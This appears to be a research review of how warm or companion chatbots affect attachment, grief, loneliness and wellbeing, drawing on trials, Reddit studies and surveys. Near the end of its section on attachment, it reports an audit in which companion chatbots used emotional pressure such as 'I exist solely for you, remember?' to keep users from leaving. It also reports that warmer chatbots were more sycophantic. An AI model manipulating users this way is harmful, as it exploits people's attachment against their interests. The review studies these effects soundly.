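The multiplier λ controls how warm or cold the model is. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it jokes, claims feelings and experiences, and expresses interest in the user, while at λ = −1 it is formal and impersonal. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The main results compare the two warm settings (above 0) with the two cold ones (below 0).

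A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can undo it by asking for a different style. In simulated tests, such a request partway through a conversation shifted models that relied on instructions by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, and models with the dial by less than a quarter of a point.

When Kirk and colleagues turned the warmth dial from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials, the model's score on tests of sycophancy also rose, from 37% to 89%. The warm chatbots were therefore probably more agreeable too. Agreement has effects of its own, so we can't tell from the trial how much of any difference came from friendliness alone.

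Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied the topic of conversation and whether the chatbot had a memory. Half the participants discussed emotional topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the other half every conversation started afresh.

### Attachment grew while the appeal faded

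The warm chatbots made people more attached. Each of the first six rows below gives a difference on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome in the main trial | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
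| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | +0.04 SD |

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness in the first row "separation distress." It rose by about two points a week across all the chatbots, including the cold ones, and faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also felt less and less understood, especially by the warm chatbots.

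The warm chatbots also lost much of their appeal. In the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was four points, both because people tired of the warm chatbots and because they came to like the cold ones more. People never found the warm chatbots significantly more helpful. Companies often train models on ratings of short conversations, which would favor warmth because that is when people enjoy it most.

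Attachment and appeal peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, the warmest setting, perhaps because people were put off by a machine that claimed to have lived a life. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their chatbot at λ = 0.28. If so, making ordinary chatbots somewhat warmer would increase attachment, but making them as warm as possible might not.

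Questionnaires may exaggerate attachment, so the trial ended with a test of behavior. Participants learned that the servers would shut down and chose whether to say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The odds were about twice as high as in a second trial, where people had just had their only session, which implies that roughly 28% of that group said goodbye. Some of this is ordinary politeness, and Kirk and colleagues did not randomize people between the two trials. The warm chatbots also did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones, because the coldest got many too.

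This attachment did not improve people's mental health. The emotional health score mainly combined measures of wellbeing, anxiety and depression, and the social health score combined loneliness and social connection. After a month, the difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 SD for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These null results are much more informative than those from small experiments on violent games, because both intervals exclude even a difference of 0.12 SD, the equivalent of the disputed r = 0.06. But the results apply to the average person in a general sample, talking for up to ten minutes a day, and some companion users talk for hours.

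Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit also shrank over the month. A study that measured only mood after the first chat would have overstated how good warmth was for people.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). Their reliance on the chatbot was also 8.6 points higher, a difference about three times the effect of warmth.

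This small difference does not necessarily mean that emotional conversations did harm. People who had them ended up about as well off as people who had only one session with a chatbot, while those who debated policy ended up better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more useful. The comparison is weak because it is made across the two trials. The policy group's improvement is also reported as 0.09 SD, but its interval, 0.08 to 0.25, is centered on a larger number, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

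Memory had very little effect, though people clearly noticed it. They rated how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100 when it had a memory, compared with 33 when it didn't. Memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their emotional and social health. It did make them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (3.0 points) and AI as more conscious (4.5 points). Warmth had a larger effect on both. People even thought that warm chatbots without a memory remembered them better than cold ones did, so a friendly manner may create much of the impression of being known.

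### What a "number needed to harm" of 23 means

Kirk and colleagues estimated a "number needed to harm" of 23 in the trial. The figure rests on a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. Gamblers, for example, can crave a slot machine long after they stop enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking (ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was) and wanting (measured by sadness at the end of each week) rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency.

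Epidemiologists use the number needed to harm to express how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with a warm chatbot − share affected with a cold one)

A value of 23 means that the shares differed by 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the odds ratio of 1.28 from the same analysis, that difference implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one.

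The pattern behind the one-in-23 figure depends only on the direction of change, so it would include someone whose liking slipped from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 10 to 11. The figure therefore does not mean that one user in 23 becomes addicted, and Kirk and colleagues did not diagnose anyone with dependence. The warm chatbots did not detectably harm average emotional or social health. They also started out more engaging, so their ratings had further to fall when the novelty wore off.

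The statistical evidence is also borderline. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. The result is best read as an early sign that warm chatbots can keep people coming back for something they enjoy less, and as a reason to measure dependence properly.

All these results compare warm AI with cold AI. The main trial had no group that followed a television series or an influencer for four weeks, so it cannot show whether a warm chatbot creates a stronger bond than older media do. People might well also be six points sadder at the end of a week with a good soap opera than with a dull one.

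### When a companion changes or disappears

The clearest signs of attachment come from people who have lost a companion. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered "let's change the subject". *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) quotes users who called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". On March 24, the company offered people who had joined before February the option to return to the old version.

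De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 afterward, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise over the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the earlier update very probably caused the outcry.

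The evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" rose fivefold as a share of all posts, from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). By comparison, 321 posts mentioned refunds. Forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines. But posts can't show how many users were in danger, because people who didn't mind the change had less reason to write, and nobody measured users' mental health before and after it.

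It is also hard to tell what people were grieving for. Role-play was part of a paid subscription, so users had lost a service as well as a partner. De Freitas and colleagues read 100 of the posts their software had labeled sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes in the companion, and in 40 the writer felt it was gone altogether. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* describes a separate study of 29 people in romantic relationships with Replika. In the article, one user calls the chatbot his wife and says he can't live a happy life without it.

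To separate grief from disappointment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a scale from 0 to 100, the users rated their expected mourning at 64 for their companion, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. They also expected to mourn the companion more than a favorite game character, but not to be significantly more disappointed by its loss. This is one of the few direct comparisons between companions and older media, and it suggests a deeper bond with the companion. But the researchers recruited people from Replika's forums, with help from its chief executive. If they had recruited from a video game's forum, the game character might have ranked above the companion.

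Experiments confirm that the relationship itself matters to people, at least when they imagine it changing. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn. They expected to mourn 8 out of 100 if the update left the companion unchanged, 51 if it made the companion cold and rejecting, and 39 if it did so but they could switch back to the old version. In another experiment, participants expected to mourn more after an update that let the companion love 600 other people than after one that improved its language (40 compared with 21). However, people often predict their own feelings badly, and these participants were only imagining a loss.

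Television has produced similar grief. The Australian soap opera *Neighbours* ended in July 2022 after 37 years, and *When TV neighbours become good friends* (Gerace, 2024) surveyed 1,289 fans over the following months. One scale measured how fans felt about losing a favorite character, with statements such as feeling lonelier now that the character was off the air. Fans averaged 45 on a scale from 13 to 65, or about 61 when rescaled to 0–100. That is close to the 64 that Replika users expected, although the questions differed and the fans were describing an actual loss.

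*Neighbours* fans with stronger bonds to a character felt more distress (r = 0.71). Some of that correlation must come from overlap between the questionnaires, since both asked about feelings for the same character. But other studies also found that stronger bonds predicted more distress. *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters* reports that 381 Israeli adults expected to react to losing a favorite character much as people react to the end of a real relationship. Inverse's *People Can't Cope With a TV Series Finale for This Psychological Reason* describes a study of *Friends* in which losing a character was easier than losing a real partner or friend, except for lonely viewers.

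Mourning rituals for someone who exists only in a medium did not begin with AI companions. When the companion app Soulmate shut down later in 2023, some of its users held digital funerals, according to *“Death” of a Chatbot*. Gerace describes studies in which television viewers performed memorial rituals for characters in series such as *Game of Thrones* and *Grey's Anatomy*.

Being rejected by a companion may be new. Replika's users still had a companion with the same name and face, but it now turned them down personally. Earlier media have no obvious equivalent, because a soap opera ends for every viewer at once, usually with a final episode written as a farewell, and a character who leaves a series isn't leaving any particular viewer. Nobody has tested whether rejection by a companion hurts more than the end of a series, and the two might cause equally great or equally brief distress.

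People can also bond with an AI that isn't sold as a companion. OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, and The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports on a study of 1,482 posts protesting the change, some of which read like grief for a friend. OpenAI brought the model back, then retired it for good in February 2026. The journal version of the Replika study, which *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarizes, compared the GPT-4o and Replika events. Both caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and loss.

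### An effect, an amplifier or both

The bond is clearly an effect of using a companion, and companies can strengthen it by changing how the chatbot behaves. Whether it also enlarges other effects depends on the effect, but it does seem to make losing a companion worse. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, after both the Replika and GPT-5 updates, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. This is only a correlation, and people with poor mental health may attach more strongly in the first place. But it would be surprising if people grieved equally for a chatbot they loved and one they barely used, and bonds formed through television show the same pattern.

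For dependence, Kirk and colleagues report a result that looks like amplification but probably isn't. Discussing emotional topics rather than policy had its own number needed to harm of 23. When they compared people who had warm chatbots and emotional topics with people who had neither, the number fell to 11, and they describe the combined effect as considerably stronger. But if warmth and emotional topics each add 1/23 and neither changes the effect of the other, the total is

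1/23 + 1/23 = 2/23 ≈ 1/11.5

which is almost exactly what they found. Warmth and emotional topics seem simply to add up. For warmth to be a moderator, the combined effect would have to be larger than the sum.

Another result fits amplification a little better. People who were sadder about the conversations ending were more likely to want AI companionship in future, and this link was somewhat stronger when the chatbot was warmer (p = 0.018). Attachment might therefore lead to more use, which could lead to more attachment. But the researchers assigned warmth at random, not sadness, so people who already liked the idea of an AI companion may have given higher answers to both questions.

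Companies may also use the bond to keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which had chatbots that used emotional pressure when users tried to leave. One chatbot wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment on the general public, this pressure made people stay longer. The working paper's hypothesis, which has not yet been confirmed, is that the pressure works better on users who are already attached, because they have more to lose. If it is right, a bond would enlarge every effect that grows with hours of use.

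From research on television, we would expect a bond to matter most for persuasion, but there is little evidence yet on companions. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style made no significant difference to how people judged a dispute, but their participants had no time to become attached. The same working paper cites a longitudinal study in which people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their other relationships. However, people can see a companion as humanlike without being attached to it, and the study relied on participants' own judgments of the effects.

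The month-long trial could provide a better test. Every week, Kirk and colleagues had participants talk with their chatbot about a moral dilemma and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. They plan to publish those results separately. If the warm chatbots were more persuasive from the first week, friendliness or flattery would be enough to explain their advantage. If the advantage appeared only as people became attached, the bond would be the more likely reason.

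## What weeks of companion use do to loneliness and wellbeing

De Freitas and colleagues found that fifteen minutes with a caring chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. The effects of weeks or months of use are harder to establish. Researchers who randomly assigned people to use chatbots for two to four weeks found little or no average effect on loneliness. Among people who used chatbots as much as they liked, heavier users tended to be worse off. Both findings can be right, because unhappy people may choose to use chatbots more.

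### Trials that assigned people to a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of talking to it (typing, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or anything at all). Neither made a significant difference to loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use of it.

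For loneliness, this null result is fairly informative, because the trial could probably have detected a difference of about 0.1 SD between typing and an engaging voice. About 327 people used each way of talking, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.22 SD without adjusting for loneliness at the start. The commentary *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025) reports that loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end very well, with a coefficient of 0.88, so adjusting for it removes about half of the noise.

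The trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely, because every participant used it. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Both changes could reflect trends in the wider population. People may also sign up for a study when they feel low and then recover anyway.

An early version of the paper, from March 2025, made stronger claims. It reported that participants were less lonely after the study, especially when the chatbot had an engaging voice, and warned that long daily use could reinforce bad outcomes. Bloomberg, Forbes and other outlets covered it. The commentary advised readers to trust the voice finding over the warning, but the revised abstract reports no significant effect of voice either.

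In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and those who finished averaged 6.6 days a week. The final analysis covered 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the games group. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (which included satisfaction with friends and family) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

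This trial is unusual because it compared a companion with an older pastime over several weeks, but it was small. It could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD (r = 0.22) or more, so it can't rule out an effect several times larger than those in dispute for violent games.

The groups did differ in how strongly they felt a need for someone to talk to, for support or for company. Replika users felt it more on days 7 and 14 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7), but by day 21 there was no significant difference. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions asked what people wanted or needed "right now", so higher scores could also mean that Replika users felt more deprived of company, or that the games distracted the other group from that need.

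More people kept playing the word games than kept using the companion. Of the 65 people in each group who answered a survey four weeks later, 40 had continued with the games and 14 with Replika. When they answered, 26 were still playing and 6 were still using Replika. Some participants may have already enjoyed the games before the study. None had sought out a companion, so the result may not apply to people who do. It is still evidence against the idea that almost anyone who tries a companion gets hooked.

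Guingrich and Graziano give more weight to a pattern within the Replika group. People who began the study wanting more company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their relationships. A mediation analysis estimates how much of an association runs through an intermediate step by multiplying the two links:

0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

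The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.33. The product is a little over half of the total association between wanting company and reporting an impact. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that chatbots affect people's social lives largely to the extent that people see them as humanlike.

Another explanation is that some people give strong answers to any question. Guingrich and Graziano assigned the activity at random, but not how humanlike it seemed, and participants rated the "impact" themselves. Among people playing word games, the link between seeing the game as humanlike and reporting a social impact was 0.31, almost the same as with Replika. Wordle is unlikely to have changed people's friendships by seeming human. Wanting company hardly predicted seeing the games as humanlike (0.08), so the groups did appear to differ in that link, but the researchers tested each group separately and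 didn't test the difference.

The people who found Replika most humanlike also tended to say it had helped their relationships, and they did not score significantly higher or lower on the social health questionnaire, so it is odd that the abstract calls the finding a possible cause for concern.

Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether more vulnerable users reported a larger impact. They classed 31 of the 78 Replika users as more vulnerable, based on measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions. These users did not report a significantly larger impact than the other 47, but with groups this small the trial could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

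### A chatbot or a stranger

At the University of British Columbia, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their co-authors randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC News reports that only the students who texted another student were less lonely afterward, while those who chatted with Sam did no better than those who wrote journal entries.

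The journal group provides a useful comparison because new students may become less lonely simply by settling in. With about 99 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, so it could have missed a modest effect of Sam in either direction. The study's abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, concludes only that a human peer "may be more effective".

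Li thinks people may need to give support as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to express empathy in return to a person. Li's explanation is plausible, but the human partners also had a practical advantage because they were strangers starting at the same university. The students might meet them, or at least gain an acquaintance on campus. To test the explanation, researchers would have to vary how much support students could give while keeping the partner the same.

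De Freitas and colleagues, by contrast, found that a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a person did, but they measured loneliness right after a single conversation rather than after two weeks.

Two more trials found little sign that weeks of use harm the average person. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a warm chatbot ended up with almost the same emotional and social health as people who used a cold one. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study in which 89 people used chatbots for emotional and social conversations while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

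### Why heavier use is not a higher dose

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The extra use may not have caused those outcomes, because participants were asked for at least five minutes a day and decided how much more to do, whereas researchers in a drug trial set the dose. Suppose a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week, and she starts talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night. She may well be lonelier at the end of the month than other participants, but the breakup would have caused both her loneliness and the extra use.

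Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for a breakup in the second week. It doesn't fully remove earlier differences either, because a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. Suppose that the chatbot has no effect and that each person's true loneliness stays the same all month. If use correlates at r with the loneliness score both times, and the two scores correlate at s, then the analysis will still find

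coefficient for use = r × (1 − s) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.3 and s = 0.88, the coefficient is 0.04. Guingrich and Graziano report coefficients of about 0.03 to 0.06 in size for time spent with ChatGPT. If these are standardized, imperfect measurement alone could produce an association as large as some of them.

The commentary also argues that lonely people may have chosen to use the chatbot more, but its example is wrong. In the example, a heavy user's loneliness falls from 32, the highest possible score, to 22. He is still lonelier than most participants, and the commentary claims that the analysis would link his heavy use to that high final score. But if the average score were 18, the analysis would predict a final score of about 30 for someone who started at 32. His 22 is well below that, so the analysis would link his heavy use to less loneliness.

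The commentary recommends analyzing the change in each person's score instead. That would remove the bias in the example with r and s, but not the effect of the breakup. It could also make the chatbot look helpful if the people who used it most happened to begin the study in a bad week.

The commentary is more convincing on how little people used the chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A few extra minutes seem unlikely to make someone much lonelier. For the same reason, the trial can't show what happens to people who talk to a companion for hours.

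Research on violent games has the same problem, because children choose how much to play. The association that Prescott and colleagues found shrank when they added more control variables, and nobody knows how much further it would fall if researchers could measure everything relevant. In the Czech data, heavy players were more aggressive than other children, but they were not more aggressive than usual at times when their play was more violent than usual.

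### Which comes first, loneliness or AI use

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to PsyPost, 26% to 30% were using chatbots for social purposes at each survey. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later. Those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated by the next survey.

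However, Folk and Dunn found the second link using a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted feeling disconnected. The study is stronger evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely. But chatbots may still make people lonely, since the broader measure was also more stable and might be slow to show a change.

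A gradual decline could explain both links. A man whose marriage is failing might turn to a chatbot in the spring and be lonelier by the autumn, whatever the chatbot does. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says turning to AI for companionship can "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness". Dunn was senior author on the trial with Sam, in which two weeks with a chatbot did not make students lonelier. The harm may take months to appear, or it may come from something else in the lives of people who seek out chatbots.

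A study from September 2026 followed people who already used a companion app. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They conclude that continued use is associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spend less time with other people. At the second survey, people who used the chatbots one SD more intensively scored 0.17 SD lower on time spent with others in person. Each SD of time with others went with about 0.14 SD more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through human contact:

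−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is a tiny amount, and the direction of causation is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues measured human contact only at the second survey. Someone who has just moved to a new city may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to chatbots more as a result. Chatbot use at the first survey came before the later well-being score, but its direct association with that score was only about −0.03 and not statistically significant. Adding the indirect association through continued use brings the total to about −0.06.

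Zhang and colleagues had no data on use between the two surveys, so they simulated it. The association with well-being stayed negative throughout, which they take as reassurance. But it was strongest when simulated use was close to use at the second survey, and weakened as they gave more weight to use at the first. We would expect this if feeling bad leads people to use chatbots more, although it would also happen if the effect of chatbots soon wore off.

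If companionship use steadily lowered well-being, the gap between companionship users and others in the same team's earlier survey should widen over time. There is little sign of this in the follow-up. The harm may have already happened, since half of the participants had used the app for more than a year when the study began. Teng and Bushman made a similar argument about the Czech study of violent games. The argument is weak in both cases because a stable gap could have other causes.

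The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. At the start, those who returned had used the chatbots less intensively and been less happy than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully establish what happened to the missing users.

Their evidence on how use develops is more persuasive. People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey later confided in them more and used them more for companionship. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots a year later, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people who start using chatbots for entertainment may therefore come to treat them as companions.

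### What Replika users write on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied what Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 users with people who had previously posted in similar ways but went on to discuss general chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or no AI at all. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

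estimate = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Subtracting each group's earlier level removes stable differences between the groups, such as Replika users having always been lonelier. Subtracting the comparison group's change then removes trends that affect everyone, such as those caused by a pandemic.

Software classified each post by its wording. The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in each comparison group, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more. Yuan and colleagues also report much larger percentages, such as 91% more loneliness than among users of general chatbots, but these are relative differences, which can look dramatic when few posts express loneliness.

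The method works only if the groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups' earlier trends were similar, but people often turn to a companion after a sudden loss. One of the 18 users they interviewed gave a chatbot the persona of a celebrity who resembled his late girlfriend. Grief in such a user's later posts might come from the loss rather than the chatbot.

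The starting date is another problem, because people may use Replika for months before they post about it. Yuan and colleagues identified users from posts made since January 2023, a month before Replika removed erotic role-play. Some people probably joined the forums to protest, so their distress could come from losing their companion rather than from using it. The software could also misclassify some posts. For example, it might count someone who writes "I was so lonely before I met her" as lonely.

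Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned volunteers to use Replika and found no significant increase in loneliness over three weeks. Yuan and colleagues, however, argue that randomly assigning people to companions would be neither practical nor ethical. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Guingrich and Graziano's volunteers may have been less troubled than people who seek out Replika on their own.

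The interviews also suggest that the average effect might be close to zero because some users replace friends with a companion while others use one to try to maintain friendships. One user told Yuan and colleagues, "I feel like Replika is enough for me", and no longer saw a need for friends. Another, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, used a chatbot to rehearse what to say.

### Companions and violent games side by side

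The table gives these results as r where possible. A positive number means a worse outcome with the companion, with more use of it, or with the warmer or more sycophantic version. For a trial that found no significant difference, the table gives the smallest r that the trial could reliably have detected.

| Comparison | Who chose the use | People and length | Outcome | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika or word games | Researchers | 155 adults, 3 weeks | Loneliness | Not significant (detectable: 0.22) |
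| Chatbot or journal | Researchers | About 200 students, 2 weeks | Loneliness | Not significant (detectable: 0.20) |
| ChatGPT by voice or text | Researchers | 981 people, 4 weeks | Loneliness | Not significant (detectable: about 0.05) |
| Warm or cold chatbot | Researchers | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | Social health | −0.02 |
| Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Researchers | About 680 adults, 3 weeks | Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.10 |
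| More time with ChatGPT | Participants | 981 people, 4 weeks | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| More social use of chatbots | Participants | Over 2,000 adults, 1 year | Isolation or social connection | Worse on one measure, not significant on the other |
| More intensive use of Character.AI | Participants | 439 adults, 1 year | Well-being | About 0.06 |
| Violent games (Prescott and colleagues) | Participants | Over 17,000 young people, 3 months to 4 years | Physical aggression | 0.08 |
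| Violent games (Drummond and colleagues) | Participants | About 21,000 young people, long-term | Aggression | 0.06 |
| Violent games in the laboratory | Researchers | Many small experiments, minutes | Aggressive behavior | 0.21 published, 0.02 to 0.15 corrected |

Several of these figures are regression coefficients that adjust for earlier scores, so they are only roughly comparable with simple correlations. The Reddit study is missing because a change in the share of posts doesn't convert to r.

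The fairest comparison is between the year-long study of Character.AI and the long-term studies of violent games. In both cases, people chose their own level of use, researchers adjusted for how they were doing at the start, and the final measurement came months or years later. The associations are about the same size, so the evidence does not suggest that companions have much larger effects than games. But the Character.AI study measured well-being while the game studies measured aggression, and a single study that lost most of its participants is much weaker evidence than the two meta-analyses of game studies. All three associations are also small enough that differences between the people who chose heavy and light use could explain them.

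The companion trials are most like Kühn and colleagues' two-month experiment with Grand Theft Auto V. In both, weeks of assigned use did little measurable harm to the average adult. The laboratory experiments on violent games, which measured aggression within minutes of play, should be compared with the short experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, not with the companion trials. In the last De Freitas experiment, the difference between a caring companion and a very limited chatbot was 0.40 SD, equivalent to an r of about 0.20. This is close to the published figure for violent games, but the difference favors the companion.

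The largest effect in the companion trials, 0.10 for sycophancy, comes from comparing one chatbot with another. It shows that a chatbot's design can matter, but not whether people would be better off without a companion. None of these trials was nearly large enough to detect rare, severe harm.

Age is a problem for every comparison in the table. The long-term research on violent games followed children and teenagers, while most of the companion studies enrolled adults. Public concern about companions is mainly about teenagers such as Sewell Setzer. The trial with Sam comes closest to that age group, since its participants had just started university. Teenagers might be more vulnerable than adults because they are still learning to make and keep friends, but they also see classmates nearly every day, which might protect them. Dunn similarly notes that the students in that trial had plenty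 of chances to meet people, and suggests that companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

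## Study designs that could settle the question

Very few trials have compared a companion with an older medium over several weeks. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering chatbots with neutral ones. Guingrich and Graziano did compare Replika with word games, but only 155 people finished. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to deliver the same material in several media and follow many more people. Such a trial would mostly miss teenagers, heavy users and rare harms, so studying those would require other designs.

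### One story in five forms

The comparison group determines what an experiment measures. Hunter, Koenig and Bind illustrate this with coffee and blood pressure in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2025). Comparing coffee with water measures the effect of everything in coffee except the water, while comparing it with decaffeinated coffee measures only the effect of the caffeine. Similarly, a trial comparing warm chatbots with cold ones measures only the effect of warmth.

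In one possible study, writers would create a character called Mara, who has just moved to a new town, and tell her story in 20 daily 15-minute parts. Researchers would then randomly assign adults to one of six groups.

| Group | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Video | Watch Mara tell that day's part of the story |
| Scripted game | Choose what to say to Mara from a menu, and get answers that the writers prepared in advance |
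| Chatbot | Type anything they like to Mara, who replies but remembers nothing the next day |
| Companion | Do the same with a Mara who also remembers them and seeks a bond |
| Yoked readers | Follow a replay of a conversation that someone in the chatbot group had |
| No story | Carry on as usual |

Mara has the same animated face and voice in every version, with her words printed underneath. Otherwise, a difference in effect between the video and the chatbot might come from seeing a face in only one of them. Participants rate their loneliness before the trial, every week during it, and three months afterward.

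The comparison that matters most is between the companion and the video. The other groups help to divide it into parts:

companion − video = (companion − chatbot) + (chatbot − readers) + (readers − video)

Comparing the companion group with the chatbot group shows the combined effect of memory and bond-seeking. Comparing the chatbot group with the readers shows the effect of taking part, because the readers see the same words but get no replies of their own. Comparing the readers with the video group shows the effect of the different material that conversations produce. The scripted game group shows how much of the difference comes from choosing between fixed options, which games have offered for decades. The group without a story shows whether any version has an effect at all.

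It matters to measure the effects of taking part and of the bond separately because they could cancel out. If taking part made people 0.06 SD less lonely and the bond made them 0.08 SD lonelier, the companion group would be only 0.02 SD lonelier than the video group. A trial with just those two groups would probably detect no difference. To separate the effects of memory and bond-seeking, researchers would need two more groups, each with only one of these features.

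The story can't stay the same once participants can steer it. One might ask Mara about her new job, while another talks about his divorce all month. Fixing use at 15 minutes a day also hides any effect that companions have by keeping people talking longer. After the first month, researchers could let participants use their version as much as they liked and record the hours. Even then, the volunteers might be less lonely than people who seek out a companion themselves.

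Researchers would also have to keep the model from changing during the trial. Kirk and colleagues used an open model that they ran themselves, so no company could update it partway through. A company can update a commercial product at any time. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on August 18, 2026, promising less friend-like behavior. A three-month trial of teenagers using ChatGPT that began in July would have tested two versions of it. However, a fixed model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

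### How many people the trial would need

An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two equal groups requires about 1,570 people in each, by the formula used earlier. A study with six groups would need about 9,400 people, and would have to recruit nearly 11,800 if a fifth dropped out. If the researchers planned five comparisons and used a stricter 1% significance level for each to limit false positives, they would need about 2,340 people per group.

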